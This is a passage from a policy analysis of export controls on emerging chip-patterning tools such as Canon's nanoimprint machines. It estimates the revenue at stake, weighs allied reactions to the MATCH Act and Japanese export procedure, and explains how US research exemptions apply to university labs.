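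Canon is also extending its older line of optical scanners. *佳能新光刻机，挑战ASML？* (王, 2026) describes a new KrF scanner, due in early December, that handles 400 wafers an hour with an overlay of 4 nanometres. Canon's first dry 193-nanometre scanner in 24 years goes on sale the same month, according to 日本時事新聞's *キヤノン、ArFドライ露光装置を24年ぶり投入 12月上旬に受注開始* (2026). In October 2025, Koch and Patel wrote that nanoimprint was the only thing on Canon's roadmap beyond KrF, but the new 193-nanometre scanner gives Canon another way to grow if nanoimprint does poorly.

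China matters a great deal to this older business, though Canon does not publish China's share of its lithography sales. Asia Times calls the i-line and KrF machines a "cash cow" and expected a substantial part of the output of Canon's new Utsunomiya factory to go to China. 王 lists swings in Chinese demand as a risk to future orders.

Canon sold ¥256.4 billion of optical equipment in 2025, according to its *First Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). This category combines chip scanners with scanners for display panels. SCREEN, a Japanese maker of wafer-cleaning machines, earned 39 percent of its sales in China, according to Quartr's *SCREEN Holdings (7735) Q3 2026 earnings summary*. If China's share were the same at Canon, about ¥100 billion of its optical equipment sales would depend on Chinese buyers. SCREEN sells different machines to different customers, so the real figure could be well above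 or below that.

### The lost revenue from a nanoimprint ban

The table shows the estimated direct cost of a ban if Chinese customers would otherwise have bought five nanoimprint machines a year, a third of the midpoint of Canon's target range. This probably overstates the effect of a new control, since existing licence requirements already make many such sales unlikely. The table uses Canon's sales for 2025 and the exchange rate in its forecasts, ¥155 to the dollar. Canon spends roughly ¥330 billion a year on research across all its businesses.

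| Five machines a year | At $15 million each | At $35 million each |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | ¥11.6 billion ($75 million) | ¥27.1 billion ($175 million) |
| Compared with optical equipment sales (¥256.4 billion) | 4.5% | 10.6% |
| Compared with Industrial Group sales (¥361.1 billion) | 3.2% | 7.5% |
| Compared with Canon's total sales (¥4,625 billion) | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| Compared with Canon's research budget | 3.5% | 8.2% |

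Canon would lose less profit than revenue, because it would not have to build the machines. At the company's average gross margin of 47 percent, five machines at the lower price would earn it about ¥5.4 billion a year before research and overheads. That is 1.2 percent of Canon's 2025 operating profit of ¥455 billion.

A loss of this size could make nanoimprint harder to justify inside Canon, where managers compare projects by expected return and KrF scanners are selling well, but it would not force the company to cut its research. Canon wants its Industrial Group's sales to reach at least ¥600 billion in 2030, about ¥239 billion more than in 2025. At $15 million each, 20 nanoimprint machines a year would supply a fifth of that increase. FACTA's *絶対王者ASMLの牙城を崩すキヤノン／秘策は先端半導体装置「NIL」／開発に足掛け10年* (2026) calls nanoimprint the touchstone for Canon's future growth. That seems too strong for a product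 that would make up so small a share of the target.

The Japanese government could afford to cover the lost revenue. Its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry has approved up to ¥11.1 billion in subsidies to help Canon expand production of i-line and KrF machines, a one-time grant almost equal to a year's lost revenue in the cheaper case.

On the rough estimate above, Canon has almost nine times as much revenue at stake in the older scanners as in five nanoimprint machines. McGuire's proposal to deny China every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers would cover Canon's new KrF scanner. Chinese retaliation could also put the scanner revenue at risk. Canon might therefore accept a control limited to nanoimprint but strongly oppose a broader one.

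Dai Nippon Printing, which makes the master templates, would also lose sales. A factory running a four-unit machine around the clock would use about 17,500 working templates a year if each lasted 50 wafers, or about 440 if each lasted 2,000. The factory could copy them from the masters itself with Canon's replication tool, so the two companies would share the lost business. Neither has published prices for templates or replication tools.

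### Why early customers matter more than early revenue

Canon's first nanoimprint customers may pay very little. Hiroaki Takeishi, who then ran Canon's Industrial Group, told the Financial Times that the first deliveries would be for trial periods. Trials give Canon production data that its engineers need to improve the machine, and a successful one gives the next buyer a reason to believe Canon's figures. Takeishi said in the same interview that Canon had largely resolved the defect problem, but Kioxia and Micron have continued to complain about it.

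The cost of a ban therefore depends on who would have first used the machine in volume. Suppose Canon has to install 24 machines in working factories before defects fall far enough to satisfy ordinary buyers. Customers in allied countries take three experimental machines a year, and Chinese customers would take five if allowed to buy them. Once the defects are under control, allied demand rises to 15 a year.

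Canon installs the 24 machines in three years if it can sell to China and in eight if it can't. Over those eight years, the ban means Canon loses 40 sales to China and another 60 to allied chipmakers, who keep buying three machines a year instead of increasing to 15 from the fourth year. At $15 million each, the 100 lost sales are worth ¥233 billion, or ¥29 billion a year. The annual loss equals 11 percent of optical equipment sales, or 4.5 percent counting only the lost sales to China.

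The result depends heavily on how many machines the allied customers take for trials. If they took eight a year, Canon would reach 24 in three years without China and would lose only the 40 Chinese sales. If no amount of factory experience can fix the defects, a ban would lose Canon only the sales it would have made before Chinese customers gave up.

Chinese chipmakers without EUV are plausible early customers, but they would learn how to fix the defects alongside Canon. The sales most valuable to Canon are therefore the ones allied governments have most reason to stop. Sales for optical parts or older chips would bring in the same revenue with less danger, but Canon would learn less from them about making advanced chips.

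### Could allied chipmakers take China's place?

Kioxia is the best candidate. Its engineers have worked on nanoimprint with Canon and Dai Nippon Printing for years. It can also afford to experiment, since it earned about ¥2.2 trillion in the six months to September 2026. But strong demand could slow the trials, because a company that can sell everything it makes has little reason to give up factory space and staff to an unproven machine.

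Kioxia's history raises doubts about the calculation above. It has been a large and committed customer of Canon's for about a decade, yet the start of mass production has slipped from 2019 to 2027. More customers could help a lot if Canon mainly lacks data from different factories and products, but not much if the obstacle is the physics of template wear. Canon says several customers are preparing for mass production, which suggests that it is not short of trial sites for now.

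The other memory makers are less committed. Koch and Patel say Micron is trying the machine either in its own research factory or by having Canon run wafers for it. SK hynix agreed in 2015 to develop nanoimprint with Toshiba but now plans to adopt the next generation of EUV for DRAM. Both companies can buy EUV machines, so they can give up nanoimprint more easily than a Chinese chipmaker could.

Research institutes can help with new uses and with measurements that no chipmaker wants to pay for. They cannot replace a factory because they process too few wafers to show how a template behaves over thousands of imprints. The Texas consortium is a useful partner for Canon, but a hundred customers like it would generate less production data than one busy flash memory plant.

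Governments could increase allied demand by paying part of the cost of trials. Canon told the Financial Times that, besides the machine, factories would need some extra cleaning equipment and mask-making equipment. In the example, five more trial machines a year in allied factories would remove the delay. At $15 million each, they would cost $75 million a year for three years, plus wafers and staff time. That is small compared with the lost sales, but the money would be wasted if nanoimprint failed.

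### Start-ups and smaller toolmakers

A small toolmaker that sells four machines a year would lose a quarter of its revenue if an export control blocked one sale. Unlike Canon, it has no printer or camera business to offset the loss. But most start-ups working on new patterning methods sell nothing to China.

Substrate, a San Francisco company that raised $100 million in October 2025, is developing X-ray lithography. It intends to use the machines in its own American factories and sell the chips, so a ban on exporting the machines would cost it nothing under its present plan. xLight wants to supply light to EUV scanners, which China cannot buy, so it has no Chinese market either. The Norwegian start-up Lace Lithography works on atom beams and has no production tool to sell, so under a control it would lose only customers it might have gained later.

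Multibeam, in California, is closer to selling in volume. Its electron-beam machines use many small columns side by side, and its first announced buyer was the American foundry SkyWater. Exporting such a machine to China generally requires an American licence already, so under a stricter policy Multibeam would lose only the chance of getting one.

The Austrian company EV Group has more to lose. It has made nanoimprint systems for high-volume production since 2015 and has a subsidiary in China, according to Asia Times. Koch and Patel say it deliberately targets less advanced products such as flat lenses, tiny mechanical devices and chips that move fluids. It is privately owned, and its Chinese sales are not public. Even its machines for optical parts may need a licence, because the 45-nanometre test for imprint tools does not include overlay.

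A blanket refusal of licences would hurt EV Group's business in a field where China already has its own suppliers, such as Qingdao Tianren and Prinano. It would also hurt German makers of electron-beam writers such as Raith, whose Chinese customers can now consider the cheaper Xizhi. In these markets, a ban would shift sales to Chinese firms without keeping advanced chipmaking out of China.

China bought about 40 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI, so losing that market would reduce what a successful toolmaker could be worth to investors. Investors in American start-ups have probably already assumed that these companies will not sell to China, so a new control would change little for them. It may even help by marking the technology as strategically important. In December 2025 the US Commerce Department agreed to invest up to $150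 million in xLight in return for shares.

Export controls can also make it harder to raise money abroad. American law requires some foreign investors to notify the government before taking certain stakes in a company whose product would need a licence for export to their country. If officials listed atom beams or hydrogen depassivation under Section 1758, American companies working on them could come under this rule for the first time. Filing takes time and adds legal fees, which matter more to a ten-person company than to Canon.

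Uncertainty may deter investors more than a clear ban would. When asked in early 2024 how Canon weighed the risk of sanctions, Takeishi said it had "come to a point where nobody knows where the risks are." A large company can wait until the rules are clear, but a start-up has to raise its next round of funding within a year or two, and investors may discount any plan that depends on a future licence.

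### What happened to toolmakers after earlier controls

Earlier controls cost toolmakers some sales but did not clearly reduce the largest companies' total revenue or research. After the American rules of October 2022, Applied Materials expected to lose up to $2.5 billion in sales in its 2023 financial year, and Lam Research expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023. Applied Materials' total sales still rose that year, from $25.8 billion to $26.5 billion. Lam's fell from $17.4 billion to $14.9 billion in the year to June 2024, but memory makers everywhere were cutting their orders then. Lam's research spending rose from about $1.7 billion to $1.9 billion.

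This is partly because Chinese factories bought more of the equipment that remained legal. Fortune noted in early 2024 that the controls were encouraging them to stock up on whatever machinery they could get. Stockpiling brings future sales forward, so these figures may understate the controls' eventual cost. It could help Canon sell more KrF scanners, but it cannot help its nanoimprint business, because there is no older, unrestricted version of that machine for Chinese customers to buy instead.

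ASML's experience with EUV is a closer comparison, because the Dutch government blocked the first sale to China. ASML's research spending rose from about €2 billion in 2019 to more than €4 billion in 2024. But ASML had plenty of other buyers, and a company still looking for its first volume customer might fare much worse.

Broader evidence on American exporters is less reassuring. Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers of blacklisted Chinese firms lost about $130 billion in stock market value in total. Their profitability, employment and bank borrowing also fell. The stock market figure reflects investors' expectations in the days around each announcement, not money the companies had already lost. The study also covers established suppliers of every kind of product, whereas a nanoimprint control would block sales that Canon has never made, so it should do less immediate damage.

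In the longer term, toolmakers risk losing Chinese customers permanently. Researchers at CSIS call the replacement of American tools by Chinese or other foreign ones "design-out." It can begin with small parts, such as the replacements Naura makes for worn components in Lam's machines. A factory that has adjusted its process to a Chinese machine has little reason to switch back, even if the control is later lifted. Canon would have no Chinese nanoimprint customers to lose in this way, but Prinano could already be established with the flash makers by the time governments decided that Canon's machine was safe to sell.

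## What would early controls cost in relations with Japan and other allies?

A control on nanoimprint would probably do little harm to relations with Japan if Japan imposed it under its own law. Japan already requires a licence to export the machine, and Canon has almost no sales of it in China to lose. The control would do more harm if the United States imposed it on Canon directly, because allied governments object to foreign rules on their exports, whatever the product. China might also punish Japan, although its measures against Japan in 2026 mostly concerned Taiwan and defence, not chips.

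### Why the control depends on Tokyo

Canon builds its nanoimprint machines in Japan, so Japanese officials decide who may buy them. The United States could restrict these sales only because the machines contain American technology, and it currently exempts shipments from Japan. If it dropped the exemption, Canon would find it hard to disobey. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis of the bill now before Congress, says Washington could in theory fine a foreign toolmaker, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology. Canon sells printers, cameras and medical equipment in the United States and would be very unlikely to risk that business to sell a few imprint machines. Washington could therefore probably stop the sales without Tokyo's consent, but it would be overriding an ally's decisions about its own exports.

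Japan's trade ministry, METI, keeps the country's list of controlled goods under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. To add a product, it publishes a draft, invites comments and issues a revised regulation that takes effect some weeks later. Imprint tools are already on the list, so METI would only have to refuse Canon's export license applications, which it could do without an announcement.

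Japan avoids naming a target country for its export controls. When the trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, announced controls on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in March 2023, he said they were "not meant to target any one country", as Taipei Times (2023) reported. He also denied that they were a ban or that Japan had coordinated them with the United States. The Japan Times (2023) noted that the American announcement of controls in October 2022 had mentioned China 20 times.

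Japan's rules are worded neutrally, but in practice they treat China differently, because China is not among the friendly countries for which exporters can use bulk licences. The neutral wording gives Beijing less to protest about and leaves METI free to approve sales. A Japanese official told Reuters in July 2023 that Japan was not adopting the American presumption of denial and would allow exports whenever possible, according to *As Japan aligns with U.S. chip curbs on China*.

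Japan could quietly block a Chinese chipmaker from buying Canon's machine without changing this policy. But formally adopting the countrywide denial in the MATCH Act would require it to give up the neutral wording and the freedom to approve sales.

### From the American rule to the Japanese one

The United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, before its main allies had agreed to do the same. Japan took more than nine months to follow.

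| Date | Step | Time since the American rule |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | The United States restricts chipmaking equipment for China | – |
| January 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands agree in principle to join | Almost 4 months |
| 31 March 2023 | Japan announces its 23 items | 175 days |
| 23 July 2023 | Japan's controls take effect | 289 days |
| September 2023 | Dutch controls take effect | About 11 months |
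| 2 December 2024 | The United States issues its next major equipment rule | – |
| January 2025 | Japan publishes a draft update | About 2 months |
| May 2025 | The update takes effect | Almost 6 months |

Japan also did less than the United States had done. In February 2023 an influential lawmaker in Japan's ruling party questioned "whether we must match that exactly", according to Tech Wire Asia's *Japan remains in a state of limbo* (2023). Japan's final list covered specific tools, while the American rules also restricted services and other items, as the trade lawyer Kevin Wolf told Reuters at the time. Part of that gap remains. ChinaTalk reports that Japanese and Dutch companies may still service machines in Chinese factories that American toolmakers have had to leave.

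Japan's 2025 update tightened controls on testing and measurement equipment, design software, materials and some chips, according to CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. That February, Japan also added 42 organisations to its own blacklist, bringing the number of Chinese organisations on it to about 110, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japan tightens chipmaking export controls amid US-China tech tensions*. Officials again said they were preventing military use and not targeting a country.

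Washington has relied more on pressure than on rewards. It lobbied for months before the 2023 announcement. The Biden administration then asked Japan to restrict servicing and spare parts, and it may also have wanted limits on photoresist, a material that China buys mainly from Japan, according to the news site Domino Theory. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials had told allies they might extend American controls to Tokyo Electron and ASML if the companies kept supplying China's advanced chipmakers. The December 2024 rule included this extension but exempted Japan and the Netherlands. The exemption was the clearest reward Washington had to offer, since it let Tokyo keep control of its own exports as long as it restricted them roughly as Washington wished.

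The MATCH Act's 150-day deadline allows less time than Japan took in either of its earlier rounds of controls. In 2023, Japan's controls took effect 114 days after it announced them, and the announcement itself followed months of talks. Slow procedures also gave Chinese buyers time to stock up. Neither problem matters much for nanoimprint, because METI needs no new list entry and Canon makes too few machines for anyone to stockpile.

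### What Japan has paid so far

China has answered chip controls mainly with mineral restrictions and threats. In August 2023, days after Japan's controls took effect, it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It added graphite for batteries in December, according to METI's *Trends in export and investment control policies by major countries*. These rules applied to every country, so they were probably a response to the United States and its allies together. China cited national security.

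In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had repeatedly warned Japan of severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools. Toyota had privately told the Japanese government that it feared losing access to critical minerals. Japan had good reason to take the threat seriously after China's rare-earth restrictions of 2010. It has since extended its export control list but has not banned servicing, which suggests that the threat may have worked on servicing, where Japan had most to lose. Japanese toolmakers' interest in service revenue could also explain that choice.

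China's 2026 measures against Japan have a different origin. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses* (Chavez, 2026) reports that China restricted dual-use exports to Japan in January 2026 without specifying the goods, and that experts feared the restrictions would cover rare earths. In February China imposed controls on several Japanese organisations, including a Mitsubishi shipbuilder.

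On 29 June 2026 China listed 40 more Japanese entities. It banned exports of dual-use goods to 20 of them and put the other 20 on a watch list, saying it could not verify how they used such goods. *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list* (Liu, Ding and Xing, 2026), a report in the state-owned Global Times, names the National Institute for Defense Studies and military research centres for ground and naval systems among those banned. The watch list includes the drone maker Terra Drone and an aircraft maintenance centre. The commerce ministry said it wanted to curb Japan's "re-militarization and nuclear ambitions", in the words of China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026). The targets and the stated reason both suggest the listing was about defence, so Japan would very likely have faced it even without chip controls.

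China's motive is less clear in the case of dichlorosilane, a gas that chipmakers use to deposit thin films of silicon and other materials. Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade. Since 8 September 2026, Chinese importers of the Japanese product have had to pay customs a cash deposit of up to 99.2 percent of its value while an anti-dumping investigation continues. China says Japanese exporters sold the gas at unfairly low prices and harmed Chinese producers. *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) describes the investigation as one of several measures against Japan since Takaichi's remarks. Protecting domestic suppliers during a quarrel over Taiwan is enough to explain the investigation, though Beijing might also have chosen a chip material because of the chip controls.

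Japan has suffered little harm that can clearly be attributed to its chip controls. The measures of 2026 should not, as a whole, be presented as the result of joining American policy. But the wider dispute between China and Japan makes a new chip control riskier, because China now has lists of Japanese companies and restrictions that it can extend quickly.

If Washington imposed the control itself, China could also respond under regulations its State Council issued on 7 April 2026. These allow countermeasures against foreign laws with "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Canon could then face American penalties for selling to China and Chinese penalties for refusing. If METI instead refused the licence under Japanese law, Beijing would have less reason to invoke these regulations,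 though it could still retaliate in other ways.

A ban on nanoimprint alone would give China little reason to retaliate, since its chipmakers do not depend on Canon's machine. Beijing would be much more likely to retaliate if the ban also covered immersion scanners and servicing.

### Allied reactions to the MATCH Act

The Netherlands has led the opposition to the bill. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He had already lobbied against the bill in Washington in June. The government now mainly wants the measure removed from the annual defence bill, because its inclusion there has made it much more likely to pass (Xinhua, 2026, *Roundup*).

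*Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that if Congress passes the bill, the Dutch government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU. The article also cites Sjoerdsma's complaint that the United States still lets some AI chips go to China while demanding stricter controls from its allies. China's state media have covered the dispute closely and have an interest in making it look serious, but the Dutch statements are public and blunt. Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called the bill "extremely unwise", and the Dutch parliament has written to Congress to object.

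Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Several ministers raised the matter with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also said Europe's controls had no leakage, which is hard to reconcile with the reported discovery of Zeiss lenses in a Chinese scanner.

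The White House has told the Europeans that the bill is Congress's own initiative, according to a senior European official cited in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). ChinaTalk expects this division to help the administration, which could tell Beijing that it has no choice, and thinks it would probably enforce the law only as far as it had to. Lax enforcement would limit both the damage to alliances and the bill's effect on China.

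Other allies have mixed interests. The bill could burden the memory factories that South Korea's Samsung and SK hynix run in China. But it would also slow the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC, which might help the Korean companies keep their lead, according to 고 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*. Similarly, Japan's toolmakers would lose sales, but Kioxia would gain from any delay to YMTC, its competitor in flash memory.

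The Japanese government has taken no public stand comparable to the Dutch one, even though Japanese companies are just as directly affected. Hamamoto (2026), the head of a Japanese company that sells export-compliance services, writes that several of the affected toolmakers, including Canon and Tokyo Electron, earn more than 30 percent of their revenue in China. Japan has a strong reason not to quarrel with Washington in public because it depends on American military support, which its dispute with China over Taiwan makes more valuable.

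Tokyo's silence does not show that it agrees. In 2023 some Japanese officials told reporters anonymously that they feared Washington's combative approach would make coordination harder and provoke Beijing for no good reason. Tokyo may also be content to let the Dutch argue for a softer bill, which would help Japanese companies too. It might even prefer an American order to making its own decision, because it could then tell Beijing that it had no choice.

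### The Soviet pipeline dispute of 1982

Washington has tried to impose export controls on its allies before. In December 1981, after the Polish government declared martial law, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the order to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that used American technology under licence. This extension worked much like today's foreign direct product rule.

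European governments sympathised with Reagan's reasons but rejected his authority over their companies, and ordered the companies to honour their contracts. Washington penalised some of those that did, then lifted the sanctions in November 1982. Japan had also objected, because the restrictions held up an oil and gas project with the Soviet Union off Sakhalin.

ChinaTalk treats the episode as a warning but expects the MATCH Act to cause less trouble. Reagan barely consulted the allies, whereas American officials have been negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands for years. Both countries have also tacitly accepted that the United States may use its rule to stop banned tools from reaching China through third countries. European leaders in 1982 saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply, while the MATCH Act mainly threatens particular companies' sales.

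The last of these differences is smaller than it looks. Sjoerdsma has called opposition to the bill a matter of national interest, and ASML matters more to the Dutch economy than any pipeline contractor did to France or Britain. But toolmakers today are in a weaker position than the contractors were in 1982. They need American parts and software every day, so they cannot defy Washington even if their own governments tell them to. The dispute might therefore end with the companies complying and their governments retaliating in other areas.

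The pipeline order was so offensive in practice because the European companies had signed contracts and were already building equipment, and their governments would have had to explain lost jobs. Canon has no comparable contracts to supply nanoimprint machines to China. An American order covering only those machines would raise the same question of sovereignty, but Tokyo would have little reason to tell Canon to ignore it.

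### Is it easier to agree on a tool with little revenue?

Supporters of early control can argue that allies will agree more readily while a tool earns little. Dutch policy fits that argument fairly well. The government blocked EUV sales to China before ASML had earned anything from them, but restricted immersion scanners later and less fully. Dutch opposition has grown along with the money at stake. China now accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales, and JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls would reduce the company's 2028 revenue by a tenth, according to 葉.

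Controls on other immature technologies support the same conclusion. METI notes that Spain in June 2023, France in March 2024 and Britain in April 2024 introduced emerging-technology controls that the multilateral regimes had not adopted. These covered technologies such as quantum computers, which had almost no export market. Japan's 2025 update included the cooling systems that quantum computers need. The governments adopted these measures under their own laws and without a dispute like the one over ASML.

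Low revenue is neither necessary nor sufficient for an ally to agree to controls, though. Japan's 2023 list covered tools that earned its companies a great deal in China. Japan could agree to this because it required licences and kept granting many of them, and its sales of chipmaking tools to China reached record highs in 2024. Companies lose money when licences are refused, so Tokyo's willingness to list a product is weak evidence that it will block sales. Portugal objected to the MATCH Act even though it has no big toolmaker to protect. Some of that was solidarity within the EU, but it suggests that governments also care about who makes the decision.

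Washington would be asking Tokyo to block nanoimprint sales to China that would earn Canon little and that Canon's chief executive does not expect to make. Tokyo should find this easy to accept, provided Washington asks privately and does not extend the request to Canon's older scanners.

Tokyo might still find it hard to justify refusing the sale. Nishimura said in 2023 that officials would look for any danger of "military appropriation". A Chinese maker of flash memory for phones is not an obvious military risk, and nobody can show that the machine will ever make AI processors, so officials would have to base a refusal on a forecast. If Kioxia's trials went well, a refusal would be easier to justify, but the tool would also be worth more to Canon.

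### Does asking early use up goodwill?

The opposite worry is that allies will tolerate only so many requests, and that Washington should save its influence for immersion scanners and servicing. Both matter far more now, because Chinese factories already use these scanners. ChinaTalk doubts that advanced tools in China would soon stop working without the makers' help, since most of the field engineers are Chinese and would stay if ASML or Tokyo Electron left, though replacing parts for lithography machines would be much harder.

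Asking allies to stop servicing machines in China would also be expensive for them. ASML earned €3.3 billion from servicing and upgrading installed machines in the third quarter of 2026, or 28 percent of its sales. (ChinaTalk says servicing in China brings in as much as 25 percent of a company's income, but this looks more like the worldwide share.) If China accounts for the same share of ASML's servicing as of its other sales, a complete ban would cost the company 5 to 6 percent of its sales. An ally that agreed to such a ban would give up far more than Japan would by restricting nanoimprint.

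Little evidence suggests that a small request makes a larger one harder to win. Allied resistance has grown since 2018, but each new American demand has also been more burdensome than the last, which would explain the resistance even if earlier requests had used up no goodwill. Japan dealt with quantum cooling and ordinary chipmaking tools in the same update, so the speculative item did not prevent action on the practical one. ChinaTalk adds that the alliances have survived much worse, including American threats to annex Greenland and to leave NATO.

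A long list of speculative requests could still do harm. METI's staff have to assess each technology, and if several never become practical, they will have reason to doubt the next American warning. This is a good argument against asking Japan to control atom beams, self-assembly and every other laboratory method at once, but a much weaker one against a single request about a machine that Japan already lists.

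The MATCH Act would probably cover nanoimprint automatically, as part of a long list of equipment, and allied governments are fighting the bill over scanners and sovereignty. Japan could therefore resist a control on Canon's nanoimprint machine that it might have accepted if it had been proposed separately. If the bill fails or Washington declines to enforce it, American officials could still ask METI separately to refuse exports of the machine, but after a public fight over jurisdiction, Tokyo may be less willing to be seen helping.

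## What would controls on research and materials do to science?

US law already controls much of the know-how behind nanoimprint, electron-beam writing and X-ray exposure, but it exempts research meant for publication. As long as that exemption lasts, new controls on immature patterning tools would affect companies much more than universities. Science would lose more if the government narrowed the exemption, or if researchers began avoiding Chinese students and partners for fear of breaking the rules.

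### How export law reaches a laboratory

Many equipment entries on the control list have matching entries for software and "technology", meaning the know-how needed to develop or make the equipment. In the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, ECCN 3E001 covers the know-how for fine-feature imprint machines, electron-beam writers, imprint templates and certain resists. This know-how falls under "NS Column 1" of the country chart, which covers every country except Canada. The rules for know-how are therefore stricter than those for the machines, though an exception lets companies share know-how with Japan and other friendly countries in return for written assurances.

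The deemed-export rule applies these licence requirements to technology shared inside the United States, based on the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. An American toolmaker therefore needs a licence to teach a Chinese engineer on a work visa how to build an imprint machine, but not if the engineer has a green card.

Universities mostly avoid these rules through the fundamental research exclusion. The policy dates from National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), published as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development. According to an announcement kept by the Reagan Library (1985), the products of such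 research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes NSDD-189 as still current.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) applies this policy to export controls. To qualify for the exclusion, researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor may still check a draft for its own trade secrets or briefly delay publication to protect a patent. The research qualifies even if no journal accepts it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. But the exclusion covers only the knowledge that the research produces, not goods or confidential information that someone supplies to the researchers.

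Suppose a university group in Texas studies why nanoimprint templates break. The group has an imprint machine, a Chinese doctoral student and a co-author at a Shanghai university that isn't on any American blacklist.

| What the group does | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a paper on template wear | No | The rules do not cover published information |
| Emails the draft to Shanghai | No | A draft meant for publication counts as published when it goes to a co-author |
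| Teaches nanoimprint in a regular course | No | The rules exempt catalogue courses and their teaching laboratories |
| Lets the student run the machine | Usually not | 3E001 covers developing and making the machine, not operating it |
| Shows the student the toolmaker's secret alignment design | Yes | The design is confidential and did not come from the group's research |
| Agrees to keep a new template recipe secret, then shows it to the student | Yes | The recipe no longer counts as fundamental research |
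| Posts a bottle of imprint resist to Shanghai | Yes | The exclusion does not cover goods |

The teaching exemption is also long-standing and appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001). A group that publishes everything therefore has few problems. A group that works closely with Canon would learn more about defects, but it would have to keep Canon's secrets from its Chinese student or apply for a licence. The law already protects the kind of know-how that the Bucy report described as most valuable.

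### The 2024 controls on quantum computers

Quantum computers are the nearest precedent for listing an immature technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (September 2024) added quantum computers, the low-temperature electronics and coolers they need, and silicon and germanium of unusual isotopic purity. Exporters need a licence for every country except those that have adopted equivalent controls, and officials normally refuse licences for China.

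The rule was much more lenient towards foreign researchers in the United States. More than half of American degrees in quantum fields go to temporary residents, and the Bureau wrote that requiring licences for researchers from China and similar countries "would be devastating to the continued progress" of the field. It therefore issued a general licence that lets employers share quantum know-how with these researchers, including people hired later. Employers must file an annual report with the details that a licence application would normally contain, and tell the Bureau within 30 days when one of these researchers leaves. Officials can still require an individual licence for someone whose access worries them.

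The same rule was stricter about two other technologies. The general licence for gate-all-around transistors, the newest design used in advanced chips, covers Chinese nationals only if they already had their jobs on 6 September 2024. The Bureau imposed deemed-export controls on advanced metal 3D printing, saying it lacked comparable information about the effects, and exempted only employees who already had access.

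Nanoimprint know-how was already on the list under an older entry, with no general licence like the one for quantum computing. The quantum precedent matters more for atom beams, hydrogen depassivation and self-assembly, which have no entry. If officials listed these techniques, they would have to decide whether to exempt all foreign researchers, only current ones or none. Few people work on atom beams or hydrogen depassivation, so the Bureau might receive little evidence about who they are and, as with 3D printing, apply the control by default. A general licence like the quantum one would avoid that outcome, although having to report on every Chinese researcher might discourage employers from hiring them.

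### A resist for light beyond EUV

In September 2025, Michael Tsapatsis's group at Johns Hopkins University and its partners published a way to make resists for light with a wavelength of 6.7 nanometres, half that of EUV, in *Nature Chemical Engineering*. "Spin-on Deposition of Amorphous Zeolitic Imidazolate Framework Films for Lithography Applications" has 13 authors. The Chinese partners were East China University of Science and Technology and Soochow University, and the others included EPFL in Switzerland and two US national laboratories, Brookhaven and Lawrence Berkeley.

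Ordinary resists absorb little light at such short wavelengths. The new films contain a metal, usually zinc, linked by small organic molecules called imidazoles. The metal absorbs the light and releases electrons, which change the surrounding material so that a developer can remove either the exposed or the unexposed parts.

The films are simple to make. According to Chemical Processing's *Johns Hopkins ChemEs Crack Crucial Chip Challenge*, the researchers pump zinc nitrate and 2-methylimidazole, each dissolved in water, into a small 3D-printed reactor. The solutions mix for a few seconds, then flow over a surface and leave a smooth film. By changing the metal or the imidazole, the researchers can quickly test many different resists.

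The paper is about coatings and test patterns, although the article also credits the researchers with making circuits too small to see. The group has demonstrated the resists mainly with electron beams. Tsapatsis still calls the results with 6.7-nanometre light "preliminary" in a 2026 conference abstract, *Metal Imidazolate Films for Lithography Applications*. The group has so far used 100-millimetre wafers, and no chipmaker has a 6.7-nanometre scanner.

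The control list already covers this resist, so adding it would not have stopped anything. Paragraph 3C002.a.2 includes any resist optimised for wavelengths between 1 and 15 nanometres, and 3E001 covers the know-how for making one. Sending a bottle to Shanghai would need a licence, but the partners could collaborate freely because they intended to publish.

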